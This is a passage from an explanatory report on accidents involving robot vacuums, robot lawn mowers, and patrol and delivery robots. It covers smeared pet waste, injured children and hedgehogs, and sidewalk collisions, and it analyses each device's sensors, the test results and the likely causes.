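Accounts differ on whether the boy's parents had contacted the public prosecutor. Lazarev said that they wanted to do so and that the federation would try to help the family. Smith wrote a few days later that they had already made contact, while Information Age said only that they were considering legal options. None of these reports mentions a charge, a claim for damages or a settlement.

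## Robot vacuums that spread pet waste

Robot vacuums can drive through dog mess and smear it around the house. "Quite honestly, we see this a lot," a spokesman for iRobot, the American company that makes the Roomba, told the Guardian in August 2016, according to Gizmodo.

He was responding to a Facebook post by Jesse Newton of Little Rock, Arkansas. Newton's Roomba cleaned the house every night at 1:30 a.m. KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral* reports that the family's puppy soiled a living-room rug between midnight and 1:30. At about three, Newton's four-year-old climbed into his bed smelling of feces. The robot had sprayed the mess with its rotating brushes and dragged it all over the home, according to The Next Web's *A Roomba tried to vacuum dog poop and it's even worse* (2016). Newton washed the vacuum in the bathtub, which broke it. He spent a week trying to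 repair it before the store replaced it under a lifetime warranty, NBC New York reported.

The details come from Newton's post, which he plainly wrote to entertain, but another household had much the same experience in November 2014. Chantelle Darby told CNN that her Roomba ran while she, her husband and their three dogs were asleep, and that she woke to find waste smeared through most of the house. In her office, the robot had run over a power cord and then kept circling, leaving circular tracks. Metz reports in *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop* that the couple threw out a rug, the cords and the vacuum. They bought another Roomba and ran it during the day, but eventually the same thing happened.

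In 2016 the spokesman advised against scheduling the vacuum if a dog might make such a mess. That helps only if somebody checks the floor before each run, and Darby's second accident happened in the daytime. Giving up scheduled runs also takes away much of what the owner paid for. Lanctot's *Obstacle Avoidance*, which describes the tests at the review site RTINGS, calls cleaning at night or while the owner is at work "arguably the whole point of a robot vacuum".

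The spokesman gave no figure for "a lot". iRobot had sold well over 10 million Roombas by early 2015, so even a rare accident could have led to frequent complaints.

### Why an early vacuum drives through the mess

Early robot vacuums found obstacles by hitting them. A heavy object pushed in the movable front bumper and closed a switch, and the robot then turned and set off in another direction. Cliff sensors underneath detected drops so that the robot didn't fall down stairs.

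A soft pile of pet waste on a rug triggers neither the bumper nor the cliff sensors. It is too light and too low to push the bumper in, and there is still floor beneath it. The robot therefore keeps going as if the floor were clear. Splinter reported that Newton's Roomba was meant to handle dust and other small debris and did not detect the waste.

The brushes reach the pile next. A side brush sweeps material from the edge of the robot's path towards the middle, where a rotating brush lifts it into the suction. This works well on crumbs and dust, but wet waste sticks to the brushes, which fling some of it outwards and press the rest into the carpet. The wheels then roll through what is left and track it onto the next stretch of floor.

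The coverage routine spreads the waste further, because it takes the robot over as much of the floor as possible and has no rule for stopping when the wheels are dirty. A robot that covers the whole house therefore does far more damage than one that gets stuck under the sofa after two minutes.

Later vacuums gained laser scanners that map rooms, but a better map doesn't necessarily keep the robot from driving into pet waste. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* explains that the scanner usually sits on top of the robot, several inches above the floor, and can miss anything low.

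### From odour sensors to a camera

Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, told CNN in 2021 that the company had been considering ways to detect waste for more than five years, including capacitive sensors, which can measure things like pressure, and olfactory sensors, which detect odours. Del Castillo (2021), in *Good News*, writes that iRobot tried both and that they didn't work. He appears to be retelling the CNN interview, since he uses the same quotation from Angle, but in Metz's CNN article Angle says only that the company considered them.

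A pressure sensor would have reacted only when the robot was already touching the mess. An odor sensor might not have located the mess, because a smell can fill a room.

In September 2021, iRobot announced the Roomba j7+, priced at about $850. It has a front camera that views the floor and more onboard processing power for recognising objects, according to SlashGear. An earlier robot, the Ecovacs T8 AIVI, also used a front camera. It was the first robot with a dedicated avoidance system that Vacuum Wars reviewed, in 2020.

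Angle said iRobot began gathering examples to train the software by buying all the realistic gag waste it could find on the internet. Staff then made models out of Play-Doh, painted them brown and photographed them from various angles and in different lighting. They also photographed real pet waste, and Angle thought every employee with a pet had contributed. Metz puts the number of models in the hundreds, while Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* quotes Angle as saying "many, many thousands". Owners can add to the image collection by agreeing to share pictures their robots take.

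### How a picture becomes a detour

A detector of this kind is a classifier, which is software that scores each possible label for an image. During training, an algorithm adjusts the software until its scores match the labels people have given to a set of photographs. The classifier can then score new images. For example, it might give one 0.70 for "pet waste", 0.20 for "sock" and 0.10 for "nothing".

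The software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold for waste is 0.30, a score of 0.70 counts as a detection. The software then works out where the object is. One way is to use the camera's fixed height and angle, since an object lower in the picture is closer to the robot. The software marks that spot on its map as blocked and adds a margin, and the planner draws a path around the blocked area. Gizmodo reported at the j7+'s launch that the robot also sends a photograph to the owner's phone, and the owner can tell it to clean around the object or avoid the area completely.

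Lowering the detection threshold makes the robot miss less pet waste but produces more false alarms, in which it leaves clean floor unvacuumed because it mistakes a sock or a shadow for waste.

Suppose that in a year a robot comes across three piles of waste and 3,000 harmless objects. A miss costs the owner four hours of scrubbing, and a false alarm costs one minute of sweeping the patch that the robot skipped. With invented error rates for three thresholds, the year might go like this:

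| Threshold | Piles missed | False alarms | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 30 | 240 + 30 = 270 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 150 | 24 + 150 = 174 |
| Low | 0.03 | 600 | 7 + 600 = 607 |

The medium threshold is best. It detects 29 out of 30 piles and raises no alarm for 95% of harmless objects. About 98% of its alarms are still false because waste is so rare.

If the chance that an object is waste is p, driving on loses 240p minutes on average and a detour loses 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1 in 241, so the robot should go around anything with more than about a 0.4% chance of being waste. This result depends heavily on how much time a detour takes. If each false alarm took ten minutes, perhaps because the blocked area closed off a doorway, the high threshold would be best, losing 540 minutes against 1,524 for the medium one.

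Lanctot writes that a robot should give pet waste plenty of room but can pass closer to shoes, because keeping well away from every object would leave large areas of floor uncleaned. So it helps if the robot can identify an object as well as detect it.

According to RTINGS's *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021, since updated), the j7+ leaves a wide space around obstacles and so misses some floor. The eufy E20, which uses lasers, gets closer and cleans more, but it occasionally hits things or gets stuck.

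### What iRobot promised

iRobot backed the j7+ with a guarantee that it named the Pet Owner Official Promise, or P.O.O.P. If the robot ran into pet waste instead of avoiding it, the company would replace the robot free of charge. Angle told The Verge that other makers claimed similar abilities but that iRobot was the first to offer a replacement when they failed.

The small print in iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets* limits the offer to one year from purchase and to solid cat or dog waste. That excludes diarrhoea, urine, vomit and waste from other pets, such as rabbits. The offer covers only a replacement product, so owners still pay for any damage to rugs. Under these terms, Darby would have received a new vacuum, and Newton would have received the same remedy his store gave him.

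The Australian version of the iRobot page lists ten models with front cameras and adds conditions. Refurbished robots get six months of cover, and the buyer needs proof of purchase from iRobot or an authorised seller. The robot avoids obstacles only if the owner has switched on obstacle detection, which doesn't work during a mapping run, when the robot records the layout of the home. A new owner therefore has to clear the floor by hand before the first mapping run.

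iRobot's promise is some evidence that the detector works, since a company that expected frequent failures would probably not make such an offer. The evidence is weak because the cost to iRobot depends on how many owners have a pet that soils the floor indoors within a year, notice the exclusions and bother to claim. The promise also doesn't include a figure for how often the detector misses waste.

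### What independent tests found

RTINGS buys its own vacuums and runs each one through the same half-carpeted room. Testers put out shoes, socks, two kinds of cable, a steel pet bowl and two small piles of fake waste, one on the bare floor and one on the carpet. They record whether the robot avoided each object and whether a person had to intervene. Any contact with the waste counts as an intervention, because even a brief touch could mean an unpleasant clean-up.

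When RTINGS ran this test on the j7+ in 2025, the robot avoided 93% of obstacles on bare floor and 58% on carpet. It avoided the waste every time and never needed help. The lower figure on carpet is therefore due to its touching other objects, such as shoes that it nudged.

Each robot makes three runs because avoidance systems don't perform consistently. Lanctot writes that the score comes from the worst run, while RTINGS' *Test Bench 1.0* describes combining all three. The j7+ figures, 93% on bare floor and 58% on carpet, fit the second description. Three runs with five objects on bare floor give 15 encounters, and 14 out of 15 is 93%. Three runs with four objects on carpet give 12, and 7 out of 12 is 58%.

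By that arithmetic, "always avoided pet waste" means the robot avoided six piles out of six, which is a good result from a small sample. If each encounter were independent, a robot that failed to avoid one pile in ten would still pass about 53% of the time. The test can quickly expose a bad detector, but it's too small to distinguish good detectors from excellent ones.

Tests that use fake waste may also overstate how well an iRobot vacuum avoids real waste. The company trained its classifier partly on gag waste from the internet and on painted models, so test props may look more like the training pictures than a real accident on a dark rug does.

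Vacuum Wars, which buys the robots it tests, uses a course of 24 objects that includes cords, toys, fabric and simulated waste. In its 2026 ranking, the Eufy Omni S2 avoided all 24, and the next four robots avoided 23 each. The ranking has no separate figure for waste, so the one object that each of those four hit could have been the waste. Vacuum Wars says it set every robot to maximum sensitivity, so a robot on a less cautious setting could hit more objects.

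Other current models do worse than these leaders. The mid-range MOVA P50 Pro Ultra still struggles to recognise waste, while the cheaper MOVA P10 Pro Ultra avoids it consistently, even on carpet. Many budget robots rely on bumpers and basic infrared sensors.

Better obstacle avoidance may also mean worse cleaning. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* summarises laboratory results from the technology site CNET for 24 models, in which strong cleaners tended to avoid fewer obstacles. The Yeedi M14 Plus avoided five of six objects and picked up just over 50% of the test debris on average, the only one of the best avoiders to pass 50%. The Dreame D10S Ultra picked up 62% but avoided only four objects. The pattern had exceptions, and these figures don't show why it occurs.

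Consumer Reports reviewed the j7+ without testing its obstacle recognition. It warned that the robot detects objects properly only if owners connect it to Wi-Fi through the app during setup.

In tests, the best camera-equipped vacuums now avoid imitation waste in most or all of a handful of trials. These results don't establish the "catastrophe-free cleaning" that iRobot's advertising promised, and nobody has published how often these vacuums fail to avoid real pet waste in homes. Vacuum Wars still advises owners of even the top-scoring robots to clean up after their pets before a run.

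### The woman whose hair a vacuum caught

On 3 January 2015 a robot vacuum in Changwon, South Korea, sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman who was asleep on the floor. The pain woke her, and she called the fire service when she couldn't free herself. Paramedics separated her from the machine, and she escaped serious injury. The Guardian reported the incident in *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner*, citing the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

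The Daily Telegraph's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) adds that it took two paramedics to free her hair from the nozzle and that she lost several strands. Both newspapers note that sitting and sleeping on the floor are common in South Korea. A designer who assumed that customers sleep in beds might not have planned for a head at floor level.

Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first called the machine a Roomba, then added an update in which iRobot said it was not one of its models. The news reports do not identify the actual manufacturer, so readers cannot look up which sensors the robot had.

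Nothing in the reports shows that the vacuum's software tried to identify the hair, though The Guardian wrote that the vacuum had apparently mistaken it for dust. A vacuum with only a bumper and suction pulls in whatever passes under the nozzle, and long hair spread on the floor would reach the nozzle before the woman's head touched the bumper. Some vacuums have sensors that detect debris, but loose hair is debris that a vacuum ought to collect. To avoid this accident, the robot would have had to detect that the hair was attached to someone.

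The machine kept running for about a minute after it caught her hair. If it then stopped because it detected a jam, that safeguard was slow. A cut-off that stopped the brush and suction as soon as the brush met unusual resistance could have spared her some of the pain, and it would not have needed to recognise hair.

### Wrong about the floor, or given the wrong target?

Newton's Roomba may have spread the waste because its software treated a soiled rug as ordinary floor. iRobot's fix seems to confirm this, since adding a camera and a classifier helped even though the vacuum's job stayed much the same.

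The camera let the robot recognise pet waste, but iRobot also had to decide that the robot should avoid it and leave some floor uncleaned, which conflicts with the goal of covering as much floor as possible. The robot also keeps farther from waste than from shoes, which reflects a judgement that hitting waste is the worse mistake. An early Roomba's coverage routine didn't rank mistakes in this way.

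The argument for blaming a poor proxy goal is that Newton wanted a clean house, but his robot was built to cover the floor. The robot succeeded by that measure, because a metre of carpet it fouled counted the same as a metre it cleaned.

With a target of minimising filth, the robot would still have smeared the waste across the rug, because it could not measure how clean the floor was afterwards. If it had kept the old target but gained a perfect waste detector, it would have recorded the pile and driven through it. The j7+ therefore needed both a new target and a way to detect waste.

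Under the third of the four questions, the early cases count as a lack of sensing, because the robot could not represent the waste that made its movement harmful. The poor proxy was a secondary factor. These cases were not misreadings, no part broke, unlike in the battery recalls covered later, and no intruder was steering. Newton did set the schedule, but that was not human error, because the product is sold to run unattended. The Changwon case probably belongs in the same category, though this is less certain because the robot's model is unknown.

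The cause can be different for a camera-equipped robot. If a j7+ with detection switched on drives into a solid pile in front of its working camera, it has misread the situation, because it can detect waste and would have gone around the pile if it had recognized it. During a mapping run, detection is off and the camera's images can't alter the route, so the same collision again counts as a lack of sensing. If the owner turned detection off in the app, the setup counts as human error. A photograph of the rug would look the same in all of these cases, so an investigator would need to know the model, its settings and the type of run.

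## Robot lawn mowers that cut children and animals

Like a robot vacuum, a robot lawn mower drives around unattended until it has covered the whole area, but it has spinning blades. The victims in the best-documented cases are babies and hedgehogs, both of which are low to the ground.

### How a mower detects what is in front of it

Many mowers stay on the lawn by sensing a boundary wire laid along its edge. Newer models use satellite navigation, cameras or lasers instead. A wire or a satellite signal helps the mower find the edge of the lawn but doesn't help it detect anything lying on the grass.

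Most mowers detect obstacles by touch. Some have a collision sensor that registers a push against the housing. Others measure the current in the wheel motors, which rises when the mower pushes against something that doesn't move. A few add ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects by their echoes. If something lifts or tips the mower, another sensor should stop the blades.

Robot mowers have either pivoting blades, which fold into a protective frame when they hit anything harder than grass, or fixed blades, which are always exposed. Some mowers also have a skid plate, which shields the blades from hard objects underneath.

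A small, soft body may not trigger any of these sensors. It may yield or slide under the housing without pushing back hard enough to register as a collision, and then be too small to lift the mower before the blades reach it.

### Injured children

In 2024 a robot mower severely injured the foot of an 11-month-old boy who was crawling in a garden in Carinthia, Austria. Johannes Schalamon, who heads the hospital department in Klagenfurt that treated him, said the boy had two hours of surgery and needed further operations, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Bub in Kärnten von Rasenmäher-Roboter schwer verletzt*. In 2025 a mower injured a three-month-old's hand, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Mähroboter boomen, Zahl der verletzten und getöteten Tiere steigt*. Babies that age can't crawl yet, so the mower presumably drove up to the child lying on the ground.

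The Austrian road safety board, KFV, found both cases by monitoring the media. It describes such accidents as rare but severe. Media monitoring misses injuries that were never reported in the news, and two cases are too few to calculate a rate. KFV also warns that older children may pick up a mower, which has its blades underneath, out of curiosity.

Conventional mowers account for far more of the known injuries. In Austria, about 920 people a year need hospital treatment after accidents with lawn mowers of all kinds. In the United States, mowers injure about 10,000 children a year, and 5% of those injuries result in amputations, according to *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*. Koskimäki (2026) describes ten injured children in Finland, none of whom was operating the mower. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the accidents, and seven of the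 children needed amputations. These numbers depend on how many machines of each kind are in use, so they don't show that robot mowers are safer.

### Tests with dummy feet and arms

The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest has simulated such accidents with artificial limbs. According to The Star (2018), all eight mowers in the organisation's 2018 test recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two drove straight over dummy feet placed to represent a crawling child. A crawling child's foot lies almost flat on the grass and can slip under the housing, whereas a standing leg meets the front of it.

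Stiftung Warentest's 2022 test had a similar outcome. Three models mowed well enough to earn a "good", but the testers criticised safety for children and small animals (Jungfer, 2022, *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»*).

By 2024 a European safety standard covered children's feet, and seven of the eight mowers in that year's Stiftung Warentest test met it. The testers applied stricter criteria, which also took arms into account, and rated none of the eight "good", according to Jungfer (2024), in *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*. A mower that meets the standard may therefore still injure a baby's hand.

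### Experiments with hedgehogs

The most detailed evidence on what these machines detect comes from *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021), which tested 18 mower models on hedgehog carcasses from Danish rescue centres. The carcasses covered four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 grams to adults of 900 grams or more. Each carcass was tested lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to the mower, and standing facing it, which made 12 tests per model and 216 in total. The mower usually started three metres away so that it would reach the carcass at full speed with its blades turning.

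No mower turned away before touching a carcass, and none detected the carcasses of young animals weighing under 200 grams. In 36 tests, a mower drove over one of these small carcasses but left no visible injury because the carcass lay below the blades.

In 107 of the other 180 tests, the mower nudged or flipped the carcass and then changed direction. In the remaining 73, it kept going over the body. The blades stopped before breaking the skin in 28 of those cases and caused injuries in 45, ranging from small punctures to a partial decapitation. The Österreichischer Tierschutzverein, an Austrian animal-welfare group, says the study found that no device recognised the animals. No device detected them at a distance, but this summary omits the 107 tests in which the mower changed direction after touching the carcass.

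Results varied widely between models. The Gardena Sileno Life caused no injuries in ten tests, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 caused them in eight out of nine. The 180 tests break down by design as follows:

| Design feature | Tests | Carcass injured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blades | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Pivoting blades | 130 | 18 | 14% |
| Skid plate | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| No skid plate | 142 | 44 | 31% |
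| Collision sensor | 80 | 31 | 39% |
| Motor-current detection | 100 | 14 | 14% |

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of each feature. The only models with skid plates were four Husqvarnas, so something else about that brand may explain the benefit attributed to the plates. Rasmussen and colleagues suspect that the more powerful motors in fixed-blade mowers also make their detection less sensitive. Pivoting blades don't guarantee safety, since the Honda that did so badly had them.

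In a follow-up study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models on hedgehog carcasses of 250 to 600 grams in six positions. This time they found no clear effect of any design feature, although only two models had fixed blades. The animal's height mattered more, and the probability of injury rose with height up to about 7 centimetres and then fell.

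That pattern fits how the mowers work. The cutting heights in the follow-up ranged from about 3.5 to 6.7 centimetres. The blades pass over a very low animal, and a tall one pushes against the housing, but an animal about 7 centimetres tall can fit under the housing and still reach the blades. The 2021 tests used each mower's highest cutting setting, so they may understate the danger to the smallest animals on lawns kept short.

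In one test, a mower turned away without touching the carcass. When the researchers repeated the test, the mower drove over it. They suspect that the mower had detected something larger in the background the first time, such as their camera.

Both studies have limits. A dead hedgehog can't run away or tense its muscles, though in a small comparison frozen carcasses gave much the same results as thawed ones. As in the vacuum tests, each model had too few trials to distinguish good machines from excellent ones. Rasmussen and colleagues recommend at least 50 tests to characterise a model.

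### Injured hedgehogs in German gardens

The experiments show how a mower can injure a hedgehog, but they don't measure how often this happens. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) documents 370 cases of hedgehogs with cuts, collected from 71 people and rescue centres through a Facebook group that ran for 16 months. Of these, 175 died or were put down, 120 survived, and the fate of 75 was unknown. Around 60% had wounds more than 12 hours old when found.

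Nobody knows how many of these cuts came from robot mowers. Berger argues that many did, mainly because Sunday was one of the days when the most freshly injured hedgehogs were found, even though German noise rules ban other powered garden tools on Sundays. However, the differences between days were not statistically significant.

Fresh wounds found on hedgehogs on Sundays are only weak evidence that robot mowers caused them. People spend more time in their gardens at weekends and so find more injured animals. Berger also counted a wound as fresh if the photographs and reports showed no maggots or dead tissue, so a hedgehog injured by a trimmer on Saturday could count as a fresh Sunday case.

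Other tools certainly caused some of the injuries. A few nestlings were cut when their nests were destroyed, and 8.6% of the cases came from January to March, when lawns need little mowing. Reports rose between 2022 and 2023, but the Facebook group was new in 2022, so part of the increase may have come from more people hearing about the group.

### Mowers with cameras

The hedgehog experiments provide little evidence about today's camera-equipped mowers. The 2021 study tested only one model with a camera, the Robomow RS635 PRO, which injured a hedgehog carcass in three of 11 tests, and the follow-up study tested no models with cameras.

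According to a 2026 paper from the German parliament, none of five robot mowers reliably avoided hedgehogs in one test, but newer models have done much better, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors. Laser sensors supply their own light, which may help at dusk and at night, when hedgehogs are active.

The German magazine *selbst ist der Mann* tested eight mowers that need no boundary wire in 2025, and one failed on safety, according to Digitec's *Robot mower tested* (2025). The top model, the Segway Navimow i105E, scored 84 out of 100 overall, but that grade doesn't show how often the mower avoids small animals. Camera mowers have the same trade-off as camera vacuums, since software that stops for every possible obstacle leaves grass uncut.

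### Bans on night mowing

Several German cities have restricted when robot mowers may run. Cologne's ban took effect in October 2024. Mainz followed in April 2025 with a ban from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise, according to the City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026). The City of Augsburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern* (2026) introduced a night-time ban in August 2026, with exemptions for overriding public interest and unreasonable hardship.

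The City of Erlangen bans robot mowers from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m. It also requires people to check for hedgehogs before using trimmers or ordinary mowers around shrubs. Covering all these tools makes sense because nobody knows which one caused most of the hedgehogs' cuts.

Mainz and the City of Bremen both justify their bans by saying that hedgehogs curl up in danger instead of running away. *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers sent a mower without blades towards 50 live hedgehogs twice each. The hedgehogs curled up in only one of the 100 encounters. They ran away in 15 and stayed on their feet in the other 84, often with their heads tucked in.

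The researchers had placed the animals in that head-down position, and staff stopped the mower at least half a metre away, so the experiment doesn't show what hedgehogs do when a mower touches them. Still, it supports the cities' point that most hedgehogs don't get out of the way. They are fast enough to do so, since a hedgehog can run at up to 50 metres a minute and Husqvarna gives the top speeds of its mowers as 21 to 39 metres a minute.

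It is hard to tell whether the bans work. Cologne's conservation authority told the City of Karlsruhe that no violations had been reported. Karlsruhe, which was considering a ban, had received no complaints about night mowing and no reports of injured hedgehogs. This lack of reports is weak evidence that owners comply or that hedgehogs are safe, because robot mowers are nearly silent and injured hedgehogs hide.

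Pressure for a national rule has grown. In January 2026 the association of German cities called for a federal ban on running robot mowers at night, and by February a petition for such a ban had more than 160,000 signatures. An earlier federal draft would have banned mowing non-commercial lawns at dusk and in the dark, but the new government had not taken it up. In June 2026 Braunschweig's council voted to ask its conservation authority for a local ban, according to the City of Braunschweig's *Einführung eines Nachtfahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz des Europäischen Igels* (2026).

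A motion in Karlsruhe proposed looking into an exemption for mowers proven not to harm animals, but noted that no standard for this existed. Rasmussen and colleagues have designed a test that could serve as one. It uses two hedgehog dummies, one 7 centimetres tall and one at least 10, with 60 trials for each. A mower is labelled "safe" only if it avoids, nudges or flips the dummy in every trial without cutting it.

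Night bans protect hedgehogs, which are out at night, but they can make children less safe. Without a ban, an owner might run the mower at night to keep it away from people. KFV recommends mowing while children are at kindergarten or school, or at least not playing in the garden. This avoids the conflict for families with older children, but parents with a baby at home all day have to keep the baby off the lawn while the mower is running.

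### Unable to sense, or badly guarded?

Human error may have contributed to the Austrian accidents. Starting a mower while a baby is on the grass is dangerous, and manufacturers warn owners in their manuals not to leave children and pets unattended around a running mower, according to the Österreichischer Tierschutzverein. But nobody steered either mower towards a child, and robot mowers, like robot vacuums, are sold to work unattended.

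Rasmussen and colleagues asked the industry to take part in the follow-up study, but only two manufacturers, Stihl and Husqvarna, supplied mowers. Most of the tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters. The researchers found that newer models generally did less harm, which suggests that at least some manufacturers have improved their designs.

For mowers that rely on touch, the most likely cause is a lack of sensing. A large hedgehog pushes hard enough to register as a collision, but a small one may not, in which case the software receives no signal to misinterpret. The cause is less clear for mowers that monitor motor current, because the software has to determine whether a small rise in current means an obstacle or thick grass. But if a baby's hand and a tuft of grass produce the same rise, no software could tell them apart from the current alone. A hardware fault is also possible in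 the Austrian accidents, since the reports include no technical inspection results.

A robot mower with a camera, like a robot vacuum with one, can misinterpret a situation. It could, for example, drive over a crawling child even though its software can recognise one. None of the injuries described here is known to have happened that way.

Contact led to wounds because the blades were poorly guarded. In the 2021 experiments, when a mower drove over a carcass tall enough to reach the blades, they failed to stop in time more often than not. Better guards would help even when the sensors miss something. KFV advises buyers to look for reliable lift sensors and for blades set well back from the edge of the housing, where a small hand is less likely to reach them.

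## Patrol and delivery robots that struck people

Patrol and delivery robots work among people who are walking, running and cycling, so they have to detect people and estimate where they will be a second or two later. Unlike mowers that find obstacles by touch, the robots in this section have sensors that can detect people before contact, but they still collided with a toddler, a parking attendant and a cyclist.

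### The toddler at the Stanford Shopping Center

The K5, a patrol robot from the Californian company Knightscope, is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). The Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto began using K5s in 2015. Each had nearly 30 sensors and laser rangefinders and a sensing range of more than 300 feet (The Stanford Daily, 2016, *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall*).

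In July 2016 a patrol robot collided with Harwin Cheng, who was 16 months old. His mother, Tiffany Teng, said that it knocked him down and ran over his right foot. Fortune (2016) reported that she told the television station ABC7 he was "crying like crazy". The foot swelled but didn't break, and he had a scrape on his leg. Teng also said that a security guard had told her the same robot had hurt another child days earlier.

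Knightscope (2016) gave a different account in its incident report. It said that the boy left his guardians at about 2:39 p.m. and ran towards the machine, which veered left to avoid him. According to the report, he then "ran backwards directly into the front quarter of the machine", which stopped, and he fell. Knightscope also said that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration alert. It dated the incident to 7 July, while The Stanford Daily gives 8 July. Knightscope's date is probably right, since its report also gives the time of day and the machine's number.

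The company gave a slightly different version to the local station KTVU. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the robot veers away and stops, and the boy looks back at his parents and then runs into it. In the written report, the robot stops when he hits it. The difference matters because a robot that had already stopped could not have run over his foot.

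A swollen foot fits the mother's account better than the company's, though a child can also hurt a foot in a fall. The lack of a vibration alert is weak evidence against her, because a toddler's foot might not shake a 300-pound machine enough to trigger one. Knightscope said its video did not show the robot knocking down a child, but the robot's cameras may not have covered the ground beside its wheels.

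The shopping centre docked its K5 robots until it finished investigating the collision, according to The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016). Knightscope apologised, called the collision a "freak accident" and published the incident report, its first on any of its machines.

If the robot was still moving when the boy turned back, its software mispredicted where he would go, and the cause is a misread situation. If the robot had already stopped, it behaved correctly, and none of the five causes applies. If it rolled over his foot after he fell, the cause depends on whether any of its sensors could detect a foot that close to the wheels.

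### How a robot predicts a person's path

Delivery robots made by the company Avride detect pedestrians, bicycles and cars, assess their speed and distance, and plan a route accordingly, a spokeswoman said in remarks relayed by KFYO, a Texas radio station. The simplest way to predict a path is to measure a person's position in successive scans, work out their velocity, and assume that it won't change:

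predicted position = current position + velocity × time ahead

For example, suppose one scan shows a child 3.00 metres in front of a stationary robot, and the next, a tenth of a second later, shows him at 2.85 metres. He is approaching at 1.5 metres per second, so in one more second he should be 1.35 metres away. The planner also projects the robot's own path and checks whether the robot and the child would get too close at any moment. If they would, the robot slows, stops or steers away. The planner repeats the calculation with every new scan.

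More elaborate software learns from recordings of people walking and predicts several possible paths, each with a probability. This helps where people behave predictably, such as at the corner of a building. But it still relies on what the person has done so far, which may show no sign of a sudden change of mind.

Robots have difficulty tracking people at short range because correcting measurement errors takes time. If each position can be off by two centimetres, two scans a tenth of a second apart can give a velocity that is wrong by 0.4 metres per second. Software reduces this error by averaging over more scans. Half a second of averaging matters little when the person is ten metres away, but at one metre the collision may happen first. A person close to the robot may also be partly outside its sensors' view.

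The same delay causes larger errors when a person turns suddenly. If a child running at 1.5 metres per second instantly reverses direction, then half a second later he is 1.5 metres from where the old prediction put him. Until the software updates its prediction, the robot avoids an empty spot and may even swerve towards the child. According to Knightscope's written account, this is roughly what happened at the shopping centre. Stopping is safer than swerving because it doesn't depend on predicting which way the child will go, but a robot that stopped for everyone nearby would make little progress through a busy mall.

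A person walking behind a departing robot is safe as long as it keeps going, so the software may correctly predict that their paths won't meet. That prediction no longer holds if the robot reverses. Before the robot moves backward, the software has to check the space behind it using whatever rear sensors it has. The person will probably expect the robot to keep driving away.

### The parking attendant in Tempe

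Starship Technologies operates six-wheeled food delivery robots, and by 2024 it was working at 30 American universities. On 22 September 2023 one of its robots knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe. The campus police report, Van Buhler (2023), contains the responding officer's narrative and notes by Jeffrey Nix, an analyst who reviewed footage from two cameras.

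The robot was on the pavement outside a parking garage. It drove about four feet west, then stopped and reversed to where it had started as a car tried to enter the garage. It stayed still as a pedestrian walked in front of it. Perez told the officer that she then waited for it to pass before crossing behind it. When she was almost completely behind the robot, it reversed, "abruptly changing direction" in the officer's words, and hit her. It kept reversing as she fell onto her back.

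The robot drove forward a few feet and then reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground. Perez said it tried to back into her a second time, and Nix wrote that it stopped before reaching her. The robot eventually drove away along the pavement, starting and stopping several times, and a car entering the garage almost hit it.

The robot probably struck Perez once and then approached her again, but the officer's narrative is ambiguous. He wrote that when the robot changed direction "the second time when it struck Perez", no vehicle was trying to enter the garage and nothing appeared to be in front of the robot. This could mean that it struck her twice, and Cortright (2026), in the headline of *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, describes it as "repeatedly striking" her. But the robot had already reversed once for the car, so the officer may have been counting changes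 of direction, the second of which knocked her down. This reading agrees with Nix's notes.

404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024) quotes a Starship spokesperson as saying that the robot had detected an approaching vehicle and was moving at "extremely low speed" when it touched the pedestrian. If the officer's sentence describes the reversal that knocked Perez down, he found no such vehicle on the footage. If it describes the later reversal, Starship could be right about the first one, but its statement doesn't explain why the robot backed towards her again. When 404 Media asked about the discrepancy, the company said that it couldn't comment in detail and that its insurer was handling the matter.

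#### Injuries, promo codes and missing data

The officer saw a fresh cut about four inches long near Perez's left elbow. She complained of lower back pain and had trouble walking. She declined an ambulance, and a colleague offered to take her to the campus medical centre. Her lawyers allege that she had a spinal fracture "resulting in lifelong impairment", according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The police report doesn't confirm or rule out this allegation, because the officer wrote his narrative about three hours after the collision and recorded only what he saw and what she told him.

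A Starship representative asked the officer for Perez's details so he could offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes", which give discounts on deliveries. The officer was unsure whether he could share her details and said he would pass the representative's information to her workplace instead. Police recorded no crime and did not cite Starship.

KYMA reports that Starship gave video from the robot to the police. According to the police report, however, the representative said he could get the footage about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock, and the officer planned to write a supplement when it arrived. The footage he and Nix described came from CCTV.

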